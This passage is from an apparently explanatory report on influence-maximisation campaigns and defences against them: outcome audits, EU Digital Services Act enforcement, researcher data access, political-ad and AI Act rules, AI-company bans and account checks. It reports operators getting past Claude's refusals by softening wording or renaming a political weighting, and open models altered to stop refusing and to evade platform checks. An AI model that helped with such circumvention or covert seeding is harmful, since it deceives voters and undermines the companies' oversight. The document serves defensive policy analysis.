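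Investigators' methods add to the problem. OpenAI can see only operators who use its models, not those who run a freely available model on their own computers. OpenAI acknowledges that the Burke Institute's operators exposed a much broader operation by using ChatGPT to write promotional posts. Researchers who search for automated accounts will miss a campaign that persuades real people to share its material in good faith.

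Dark Clark is a real example of this concern. It is the most successful operation that OpenAI has disrupted, but its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Linvill told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". If the operators had written their own reports, the public might still not know that Russia was behind the story about the Peruvian schools.

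Selection can also make campaigns look more successful than they usually are, because widely shared stories attract more journalists and researchers and leave more evidence to investigate. The 11 stories about Zelensky were well documented before the Clemson researchers chose them, so the average Storm-1516 story may have done worse than 8%. Companies that sell protection against influence operations, and officials who want a budget for it, also have reasons to publicise the alarming cases.

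Musulan and colleagues point out that operators can learn from public reports how investigators detected them, and adapt their later campaigns. Exposed campaigns may therefore be less skilful than current ones, even if investigators caught a representative sample at the time.

A hidden campaign could have excellent seeds without anyone outside it knowing. But if it greatly changed what a whole country believed, the change would be hard to hide from opinion surveys, even if the people behind it stayed anonymous. The failure to find an optimised campaign is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and somewhat stronger evidence that none has had an enormous effect. Smaller effects, such as a few thousand voters in one city believing a false story about a candidate, could easily go unnoticed.

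## Review and auditing of objectives, algorithms and platforms

Investigators usually expose a campaign after it has begun, and they may never find a skilful one. Reviewers could examine an algorithm's objective earlier, before anyone uses it to choose seeds. Regulators could also require platforms to look for manipulation on their own services, as the European Union already does. These checks would probably catch some mistakes by honest users, but there is much less evidence that they reduce deliberate manipulation.

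### What researchers propose

The fullest proposal comes from Cao and colleagues, whose method chooses seeds by the outcomes they produce rather than by reach. They warn that others could use it for manipulation, discrimination or the spread of harmful content, and that a good total can hide harm to particular groups. They call for five safeguards:

- domain review, a check of the objective by people who know the field of use
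- audits of the outcomes in each subgroup
- limits on harmful or manipulative interventions
- privacy protection for the network data
- monitoring after the campaign starts, in case the network changes.

A single sentence in an appendix covers all five. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, has no such list. Its impact statement mentions many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is almost identical to a sentence that the machine-learning conference ICML offers to authors whose work raises no unusual concerns. Having to write an impact statement was evidently not enough to get the researchers to mention a danger they later described.

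Cao and colleagues did not test the safeguards. In their simulations on real networks, they randomly assigned each person to one of three types, which differed in how strongly people were influenced by their contacts. No neighbourhood or minority responded differently from the rest, so the simulations could not show whether an audit would find a community that a campaign had harmed.

Two papers from 2025 warn of the same danger but propose less to prevent it. Tian and Rizoiu acknowledge that their estimates of online influence could help somebody pick influential users to spread harmful content. They suggest connecting the method to existing content moderation and limiting the measurement of individuals. That limit is hard to reconcile with their case study, which ranks 492 individual X users by influence. Their university's ethics committee approved the data collection, but such committees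 mainly protect the people in a dataset, not those whom a later user of the method might target.

In *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite posts so that more people would share them, rather than choosing better seeds to enlarge the cascade. They trained a model on past behaviour in a network of 13,863 users of the Chinese platform Weibo to estimate the probability that one user would repost a given text by another, then used these probabilities in the independent cascade model. The original posts reached an estimated 122 users on average. A plain instruction to make the text more engaging raised this by 11%, averaged over three language models, and adding sample posts to the instruction raised it by up to 17%. Nobody published the rewritten posts, so these gains are only as reliable as the estimates.

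The researchers admit that malicious users could spread misinformation this way and that their work offers no direct countermeasure. They argue that such users may already be doing it, and that simulating the tactic is a first step towards a defence. They also published their code. Their experiment ran into one existing safeguard, because Meta's LLaMA 2 often refused to rewrite the posts. They left it out and used three other models, as a malicious user could.

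### Who would review, and what they could refuse

Cao and colleagues do not say who should carry out their five checks or what powers the reviewers should have. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Safeguard | Who could do it | What they would need to see | What they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain review | Outside specialists in the field of use | The message, and the objective as it appears in the code | An objective that rewards harm or measures the wrong thing |
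| Subgroup audit | Statisticians, with members of the groups affected | Predicted and actual outcomes for each group | Seeds that leave a group worse off than no campaign would |
| Limits on manipulation | An ethics board | Who the message will seem to come from | False claims, hidden sponsors and invented personas |
| Privacy protection | A data-protection officer | Where the network map is stored and who can copy it | Keeping the map after the campaign ends |
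| Monitoring | The operator and an outside reviewer | Forecasts next to actual results | Carrying on when the two differ widely |

An ethics board cannot rely on fact-checking alone because, as Musulan and colleagues point out, people can present true information in a manipulative way. They distinguish persuasion, which gives people reasons or information, from manipulation, which often deceives them or works without their awareness. The board should ask who is behind a message as well as whether it is true. Even if the research that Dark Clark's unwitting staff produced was entirely accurate, the hidden Russian sponsor would still have been a good reason to refuse it.

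### A vaccine campaign under review

Suppose a health agency wants to seed information about a vaccine in a city of 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom belong to a linguistic minority. The agency has a map of who talks to whom and enough money to recruit 200 seeds. The figures are invented.

The domain reviewers start with the objective. If the agency plans to maximise reach, the reviewers should object, because a person who is already vaccinated adds as much to reach as one who is undecided. They might ask the agency to maximise the expected number of extra vaccinations instead. They would also check that the message is medically correct and that the agency has a sound basis for its estimates of how people respond.

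The subgroup auditors then look at where the extra vaccinations occur. Suppose that the algorithm is comparing two sets of seeds.

| Change in vaccinations | Seeds A | Seeds B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | +900 | +700 |
| Minority | −50 | +100 |
| Total | +850 | +800 |

The algorithm chooses A, which has the higher total. Vaccinations in the minority fall under A because the message reaches people there mostly through residents they distrust. The auditors can find this by adding up the outcomes separately for each group g:

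F_g(S) = the sum of E[Y_i] over everybody in group g,

where Y_i is 1 if person i gets vaccinated and 0 otherwise. They can then require F_g(S) to be at least as high as it would be without a campaign, for every group. B passes this test and A fails. Choosing B costs the city 50 vaccinations in total, so whether to impose the requirement is a moral and political decision as well as a statistical one. The greedy algorithm's usual guarantee also doesn't cover a requirement of this kind.

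This audit depends on the accuracy of the model that produced the forecasts, and the forecasts are difficult to check afterwards. Suppose that 40% of people normally get vaccinated, and the auditors compare the city's minority with 10,000 similar people elsewhere. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least 1.9 percentage points. The predicted harm from A is 50 people in 10,000, or half a point, so they would probably miss it. The difference would be even harder to detect if neighbours influence each other, as seeding assumes.

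The agency could monitor the campaign and stop it if early results fell far short of the forecast, but cascades vary so much that a strict rule would often stop a campaign that was working. Monitoring also detects errors rather than bad intentions, because the results would match the forecast if somebody used the method competently to mislead people.

The most serious misuse could begin after the review is finished. The approved seed list names residents who are good at spreading health news. An employee or contractor who copied it could use it to spread a forged warning about the same vaccine. Someone with access to the fitted model could search for the seeds that would reduce vaccination most. The reviewers would not have approved either use and might never learn of it.

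The agency could lower this risk by keeping the map and the model on a system that records every run, and giving each recruiter only the names they need. Reviewers could then inspect what people ran instead of relying on a description in an application. Somebody could still copy names by hand, but a few names are much less useful than the whole model.

None of the three papers provides evidence that review or subgroup audits reduce harm. The evidence that these checks address a real problem is better. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, targeting one political group reduced the average damage to the network but left that group worse off, which a check of the average alone would have missed.

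### Users who avoid review

The main objection to review is that malicious users, such as a Russian operator posing as a Peruvian education authority, will not submit their plans to an ethics board. Review would then delay honest health campaigns without stopping the dangerous ones.

This is true of covert operators, but platforms, large advertisers and public agencies are better placed to use influence maximisation. Platforms already hold the data that the algorithms need, and large advertisers and public agencies can buy or collect some of it. These organisations have offices, budgets and legal duties, so a government can require them to accept review. They can also do harm without intending to, as the vaccine example shows.

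Review could also cover some deliberate manipulation, because many campaigns rely on hired firms. Musulan and colleagues cite an estimate, probably too low, that political campaigns gave such firms contracts worth about $60 million between 2009 and 2020. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* calls for regulating this market as a priority. A law could require firms to disclose their clients and objectives, and public agencies could make outside review a condition of their contracts.

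Review fails when the authority in charge of it wants the manipulation. Musulan and colleagues list governments and political parties among those running manipulation campaigns, and a ministry that hires a propaganda firm is unlikely to let an independent board stop it. Reviewers in another country could refuse to let their own companies help, but they would have no power over the ministry. Nobody can recall code that researchers have already published, either.

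### Risk assessments and audits in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

- **Article 34** requires each of these companies to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, including risks to elections and public health. The company must consider its recommendation and advertising systems, and whether people are manipulating the service through inauthentic or automated use.
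- **Article 35** requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- **Article 37** requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance and to give the auditors the data they need.

The auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to say how it will follow their recommendations or why it won't. The auditors cannot block an algorithm, and only a regulator can impose a penalty. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

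Companies have published audit reports since late 2024. These reports are weak evidence of how much manipulation remains, because auditors assess compliance. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a policy, a team and software for removing inauthentic accounts without estimating how many of those accounts the platform misses.

For a more direct test, auditors could, with the platform's permission, open 200 harmless inauthentic accounts without telling the moderators which ones they were. If the platform removed 120, its detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Unlike a description of the procedure, this test would measure whether the safeguard works. The result would apply only to accounts like the ones the auditors had made, and a skilful operator's accounts might last longer.

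The enforcement case closest to covert seeding is the European Commission's investigation into TikTok, which opened after the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, when Romanian authorities reported large disinformation campaigns and bots on the platform. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled that round within two weeks, and voters elected a president in May 2025. In October 2026, DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reported that the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence. The investigation might improve TikTok's defences in later elections, but it came too late to affect this one.

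The Commission has moved further on other harms. Sarah K's (2026) overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. In November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding about TikTok's recommendations, which can draw users into ever more videos about subjects such as sadness and body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

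The EU's case against TikTok resembles domain review because it questions the algorithm's objective, although it does not concern inauthentic accounts. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's practice of recommending whatever keeps users engaged. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but, according to the Commission, failed to analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards.

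One case against Meta involves inauthentic accounts, although they were promoting scams. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) says that millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of views in the EU. Meta allegedly failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts posting them in bulk, often automatically. The risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk assessments.

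If the Commission is right, four rounds of self-assessment did not fix a problem that Meta itself had identified. Scammers tend to be easier to notice than political operators because scam victims lose money and complain. The findings against TikTok and Meta are preliminary, and both companies can still contest them. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this stage.

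The Commission has completed at least one case that bears on deception about identity. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy the blue check mark that had once shown an account was verified. Musulan and colleagues note that X also gives paying users' posts more exposure, so the mark could help an impostor reach more people as well as seem credible. However, the check mark breached the DSA's rule against deceptive design, not the duties to assess and reduce risks.

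The Commission is also revising its election guidelines for platforms. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026), the existing guidelines date from 2024 and describe how large platforms should assess and reduce risks to electoral processes. The European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* cites generative AI and increasingly sophisticated manipulation as reasons for the update. The consultation opened on 10 November 2026. Eight days later, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported Russian interference aimed at Spain's 29 November elections, which took place under the old guidelines.

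The DSA is therefore better suited to persistent weaknesses than to individual campaigns. A platform that lets thousands of inauthentic accounts operate for years risks a fine, but the DSA won't stop an operator who needs one rumour to spread for two weeks unless the threat of a fine has already led the platform to improve its defences. These cases do not show whether that has happened.

### Detection dashboards, stress tests and an observatory

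*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* proposes faster defences against large groups of coordinated AI accounts. Platforms would continuously run detectors that look for clusters of accounts that behave alike and for sudden joint shifts in topic or sentiment. Independent auditors would check the detectors, and public dashboards would show the results, so that neither a company nor a government could quietly use the detectors to suppress critics. Users could also install an "AI shield", software on their own devices that labels or hides suspicious posts.

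The paper acknowledges that this plan faces a difficulty, because existing detectors look for suspiciously similar accounts, while AI agents can vary their style and timing. Even a good detector would flag many real people. Suppose 100,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts are inauthentic, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users. It would flag 90,000 inauthentic accounts and 999,000 real ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be inauthentic.

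A dashboard could still be useful if it reported unusual activity across groups of accounts and left people to investigate. Labels on individual posts are riskier. They worked well in the simulation by Ren and colleagues, where every label was correct, but a shield based on the detector in this example would mostly label posts by real people.

Detectors of this kind would also miss campaigns that need few accounts, such as Dark Clark's approach to schools and Storm-1516's use of influencers. The paper itself suggests that AI agents might work at the edges of a network rather than at its centre, so a platform that watched only its hubs could overlook them.

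Researchers would run stress tests before each election to prepare the detectors. They would build an artificial copy of a platform, with a similar network, posting rhythm and recommendation system, then release hostile AI agents into it and adjust the detectors to catch whatever they missed. These tests could include an attacker who uses an influence-maximisation algorithm, which the Indiana University simulations did not. They would also share the weaknesses that Ye and colleagues found in other simulations with language-model agents, so a detector might pass the test and fail on the real platform. Researchers could check for this by testing the detector on past campaigns that were not used to develop it.

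The paper also recommends using AI to answer manipulation with accurate messages that are clearly labelled as AI-generated and supervised by humans. This proposal has some experimental support from work the paper cites by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. However, the participants had agreed to those conversations, and people who encounter an official chatbot during a political argument may be less receptive.

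Finally, the paper proposes an AI Influence Observatory backed by the United Nations. Platforms and AI companies would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and civil-society groups would add their own reports. It would issue rapid warnings, ranked by likely harm and by how confident it was about the source, and keep a public database of verified incidents. Its governing board would include delegates from member states alongside independent technologists, engineers and watchdog groups.

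Each AI company or platform sees only part of a campaign, so an observatory that combined their records might reveal operations that none of them could identify alone. But some member states run influence operations themselves, and their delegates would have reasons to delay a warning or dispute its source. The observatory would also have no power to remove an account or stop a campaign.

The paper reports no trial of the dashboards, the stress tests or the observatory. Governments could test rapid warnings fairly cheaply by issuing them for a random selection of verified incidents and comparing how far false stories spread with and without a warning. A warning might slow a story by alerting journalists and moderators, or draw attention to a story that was about to die out.

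## Limits on network data, advertising tools and AI services

Limiting the resources a campaigner needs can hinder even people who don't submit their plans for review. The basic algorithm can't be restricted, because Kempe and colleagues published it in 2003 and free software now implements it. But it needs a map of the network to choose seeds, and methods that maximise outcomes also need records of past cascades. To deliver the message, a covert campaigner needs advertising space or accounts that people believe. Platforms and AI companies control much of what campaigners need and can refuse to provide it.

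Each restriction also has a cost for people who mean no harm.

| Restriction | What a campaigner loses | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Closing platform data | Maps of who follows whom, and records of what spread | Researchers and outside auditors |
| Limits on political advertising | Quick delivery to a chosen audience | Parties and campaign groups with few followers |
| Bans by AI companies | Cheap writing, translation and programming | Honest users whose requests look suspicious |
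| Checks on new accounts | Large numbers of inauthentic accounts | People who lack documents or need anonymity |

### Closing off network data

Platforms used to share much of this data freely. In the mid-2010s, about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz by a University of Cambridge researcher, and Facebook let the quiz collect data about their friends as well. Cambridge Analytica obtained its data this way, covering up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Each installation therefore exposed the data of roughly 300 other people on average. Facebook ended this kind of access in 2015.

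Researchers kept other ways to get data for longer. Twitter, now X, had a free interface that let academics' software collect posts in bulk, and Meta ran CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X withdrew the free interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

These closures make it harder for outsiders to map a platform, but they restrict access by ability to pay rather than by purpose. X still sells its data. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access X offered to approved researchers was equivalent to a package anybody could buy for $5,000 a month. That is $60,000 a year, which would stop most doctoral students but not a government or a large political consultancy. Bruns (2026), in the conference notes *Making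 Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, records the complaint that platforms generally argued their data were too sensitive to trust to researchers, while regularly selling such data to paying customers.

Closing the interfaces has certainly made manipulation harder to measure, but there is no good evidence that it has reduced manipulation. Shao and colleagues needed 14 million tweets for their study of likely bots, and few university teams could now afford to repeat it. A platform that closes its data to outsiders still has its own network data, so the restriction does nothing to prevent misuse by the platform or an employee.

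Records of how users respond to posts are easier to protect than maps of who follows whom. Follower lists are often visible to any user, but only the platform has a record of who saw a post and scrolled past it. Without that record, a campaigner can't distinguish contacts who ignored a message from those who never received it, and so will misjudge how likely one user is to influence another.

### Researchers' access under Article 40

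Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to keep data from campaigners while still letting auditors see it. It provides two routes to access, both limited to research on systemic risks in the EU.

- **Article 40(12)** covers data that anybody can see on the platform, such as public posts. Since 2023, very large platforms and search engines have had to give qualifying researchers access without undue delay.
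- **Article 40(4)** covers data that outsiders can't see. National regulators vet each application, and researchers have been able to apply since October 2025.

Researchers on either route must be independent of commercial interests, which would exclude a political consultancy, and must be able to keep the data secure. For non-public data, they must also belong to a research institution and commit to publishing their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025).

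X was the first company to be fined under the DSA. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches: the paid blue check mark, an unreliable archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers collecting public data. The third accounted for €40 million of the fine.

Republicans on a US House committee made the text of the decision public in January 2026. In Marsh and Seiling's account, X barely processed applications. For five months after the duty began, it had no defined procedure and granted no requests. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of requests. It mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It also turned away researchers from outside the EU and interpreted systemic risk so narrowly that a study of how hostile actors used X could fail to qualify.

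The Commission rejected these restrictions. It also found that a platform may not use its terms of service to stop qualifying researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages. Researchers auditing covert campaigns may lose evidence if they have to wait for the platform's permission.

Correcting the problem has been slow. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, as EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports. X then had six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The deadline falls in January 2027, more than three years after the duty took effect.

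Access to non-public data has been slower still. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had obtained any data. In mid-September, Bruns noted that regulators had still not approved any requests.

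In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team describes applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. Although two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, the regulator found the application inadequate on five of seven counts. For example, it found that the team had not sufficiently proved its independence from commercial interests or its ability to keep the data secure.

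Strict vetting has a purpose, since Cambridge Analytica got its data through an academic. But 80 working days is far too long to help in a dispute like the one over Romania's 2024 election. This route is better suited to questions that stay relevant for years, such as how much friends influence each other. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments, which could help answer that question. The same results would be very useful to a campaigner estimating link probabilities, so the argument for vetting is strongest for the most valuable data.

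### Choosing seeds without a map

Campaigners could still use friendship-nomination targeting if all network data were closed to them, because it needs no map of the network. In the eight-person network, the best pair of seeds chosen with a map reaches 4.5 people on average, while a random pair reaches 2.83. A nominated pair reaches about 3.3 if every link is a friendship and the two seeds must be different people. Nomination therefore recovers roughly 30% of the reach lost here by not having the map.

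Four random seeds would do better than any pair in that network, so withholding network data is a serious obstacle only when seeds are expensive or few. It is a serious obstacle for a campaign that has to win over real people one at a time, but not for one that can post from a thousand accounts.

A covert operator who can't send out interviewers would have to take nominations from public lists of whom each user follows. Platforms could prevent this by hiding the lists by default, but that would make it somewhat harder for users to find people they know.

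### Political advertising in the European Union

Advertising lets a campaigner choose an audience without finding seeds. The platform already has data on its users' ages, locations and interests, and delivers the message to those who match the campaigner's description. A campaigner could also advertise to chosen seeds and rely on sharing to spread the message further.

Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, limits this for political advertising in the EU. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements, or to optimise their delivery, must meet three conditions:

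- They collected the data from the person concerned, rather than buying or inferring it.
- The person explicitly consented to the use of the data for political advertising.
- The targeting does not involve profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health or political opinions.

The regulation also forbids targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age. Advertisements must carry a label identifying the sponsor, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy them in the three months before a vote.

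The third condition overlaps with the DSA, which bans platforms from showing any advertisement, political or not, based on profiling with sensitive data. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's board of data-protection authorities (EDPB), explain that this ban holds even if the platform would otherwise have a valid legal basis for using the data, such as the user's consent.

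Influence maximisation probably falls under the regulation when the message is a political advertisement. The rules on delivery cover techniques that use automated processing of personal data to increase an advertisement's circulation or reach, which describes a seeding algorithm fairly well. Meeting the conditions would be very difficult because each link in a network map is information about two people, and both would have to consent. If one person in ten consents, and friends decide independently, only 1% of links could be used, leaving a nearly useless map.

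The regulation does not apply to political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and hidden sponsors will ignore it. A political message that an influencer is paid to post does count as advertising, but regulators first have to discover the payment.

The largest effect so far came from companies leaving the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules applied. Meta announced a similar ban in July 2025, which also covered advertisements about social issues. Both argued that the requirements were too difficult or uncertain to implement. Their bans include untargeted advertisements, which the regulation allows. Politicians can still post to their followers for free, so the burden falls mainly on newcomers and on campaign groups with a small following.

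The best evidence on the effects of ending political advertisements comes from the United States. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. The result suggests that ending such advertisements would neither harm nor protect voters much. But most of the presidential advertisements went to a party's own supporters, and the experiment did not test deceptive ones. It also can't show what happens when campaigns move their money elsewhere. If some of it goes to undisclosed payments to influencers, the public will know less about who is trying to persuade them, because the platforms' public archives record only advertisements.

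### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies to techniques rather than to advertisements. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

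Seed selection alone would probably not break this rule, because it only determines who receives a message first, and any deception is in the message or the sender's identity. It might also fall outside the Act, which covers AI systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission's guidelines on that definition exclude some traditional optimisation methods and rules of thumb, so the greedy algorithm, run on link probabilities entered by hand, might not count as AI. Cao and colleagues' method is more likely to count because it learns from past cascades.

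Suppose a company sells software that runs a complete campaign. It finds indebted pensioners, writes them false investment advice and picks the acquaintances most likely to pass it on. The software exploits a vulnerability and causes financial harm, so Article 5 would very likely apply to the whole system, including the seeding. The rule is harder to apply to a political rumour, because persuasion experiments mostly find small average effects and a regulator would struggle to prove that a particular voter would have decided differently without it. A false message about where to vote would be an easier case, because the harm is the loss of a vote.

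The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. But it exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as those that organise or optimise a campaign's logistics. A company could argue that this exemption covers a list of seeds. Neither provision is known to have stopped an influence operation, and covert operators abroad have little reason to fear a fine.

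### Rules on AI services

AI companies can act faster than regulators because they can close an account at once. Their rules differ more on open political work than on covert campaigns. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic, which makes Claude, relaxed a similar ban in September 2025. It now permits more political writing but forbids deceptive uses and voter targeting.

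OpenAI and Anthropic both treat concealment as central to an influence operation. OpenAI defines covert operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing who is behind them or what they intend. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a broader definition, under which operators typically conceal the origin, sponsorship or coordination of their work. A health agency that openly recruits volunteers to spread vaccine information would be acceptable to both companies.

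The rules are especially hard to enforce against seed selection, because a request to find the 50 most influential people in a network looks the same from an epidemiologist as from a propagandist. Refusing it would achieve little, since the user could run published software instead. The companies therefore have to look for signs of a campaign in the user's other activity.

A social media platform usually sees a campaign once posts are circulating, but an AI company may see the operators plan it, choose targets and draft the material. Anthropic's investigators lose sight of the campaign when the material leaves Claude, so they rely on public sources and other companies to find out what happened next. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to detect similar activity, and share identifying details with other companies. Outsiders also help, as when a group that tracks the mercenary company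 Wagner sent the tip that started the investigation of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters came closest to algorithmic targeting. The report links it to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's operators used Claude to combine census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, and to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by sensitive subjects such as race and religion. They also ran about a thousand fake accounts. This is microtargeting by constituency, and the report does not describe the operators using a map of who influences whom.

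When Claude refused some of the operators' requests, they negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same result. Similarly, in the Central African case, Claude objected to the political weighting in a system for scoring radio staff, so the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scores. Refusals were more effective when the harm was clear from the request itself. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for security forces to act against, the operator used anonymous sources instead.

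A ban can also come late. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising agency's network before the network built a real audience, but by then it had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles identified drew little response, but this is weak evidence that the ban prevented anything, because many influence operations that nobody has banned also draw little response.

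Some operators return after a company exposes them, or use another company's tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier, and that also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published details, so sharing helps. If each company needed three months to discover an operation, an operator who moved between four companies could work for a year unless the companies warned each other.

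Blocking whole countries has been less successful. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, but Bot Mutiny reports that the operators of Dark Clark used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the users behind the Burke Institute did the same. Anthropic also found operators using foreign phone numbers and third-party services to hide who they were.

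Banning an operator from an AI service mostly removes cheap labour. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI does not solve propagandists' main problem, which is distribution. Anthropic's findings two years later are consistent with this, because the operations with the widest real audiences were those that state broadcasters carried, and losing access to Claude does not take away that outlet.

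Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, which choose the cases they publish. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of it. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which requires risk assessments, audits and data access for researchers. Researchers could then find out how many operations OpenAI misses, if they can get the data without exposing ordinary users' conversations.

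### Downloadable models

None of these rules binds somebody who runs a model on their own computer. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anybody can download and modify a copy. The developer can't see what users ask the copy to do, and has no account it could close to stop misuse. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

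*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) anticipated that propagandists might adapt models for persuasion instead of using general ones. By 2026, some operators were modifying downloadable models for covert campaigns. The Israeli company IntelEye built its agents on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to The Jerusalem Post. US officials said developers had altered such models so that their agents could evade the checks platforms use to verify users.

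In the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model made much more difference to open models than to commercial ones. A campaigner who has to leave a commercial service might therefore lose less persuasive power than the difference in general ability between the models suggests.

Governments could restrict the release of future models, but they couldn't recall copies that people already have. Restrictions would also burden researchers, small companies and anyone who prefers not to send private data to an AI company. They would have to be international to work, since a campaigner can download a model published anywhere. Bans by AI companies are still worthwhile, because operators make mistakes, as Dark Clark's did, and many prefer the convenience of a commercial service. But bans can't be the main defence against an operator with technical staff.

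### Limits on creating accounts

Someone who downloads a model still needs accounts on a platform that someone else runs. So few of the accounts IntelEye bought worked that each usable one cost about ten times the purchase price. Platforms can raise the cost further by requiring a phone number, limiting how much new accounts can post, and removing groups of accounts that share equipment or behave alike.

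These checks stop operators from looking like a crowd, a tactic that did great damage in the Indiana University simulations. But operators adapt, as the Malaysian platform did by making new accounts appear real for a period before using them. This defeats rules that restrict accounts only in their first days.

Proof of personhood is a stricter check that would give each person a single digital credential showing that they are a real and unique human, ideally without revealing their name. A platform could then limit everybody to one or two accounts, so an operator who wanted a thousand would have to rent credentials from hundreds of people. If each credential rented for $20 a month (an invented price), 1,000 of them would cost $20,000 a month. This might stop a small firm, but a government could easily pay it. Anyone who rented out a credential could also reveal the operation.

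The burden on honest users depends on the design. A system based on identity documents excludes people who have none, and a leaked list of names could endanger dissidents. The EDPB advises platforms to avoid age checks that would let them identify users unambiguously, and the same concern applies to these systems. Systems that scan faces or irises need no documents but collect data that people cannot change if somebody steals it. No large social network is known to require such a credential from all users, so there is no field evidence that it reduces manipulation.

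Even a perfect system would only prevent one person from posing as many people. The influencers who spread Storm-1516's stories and the supersharers of false news would still pass the test.
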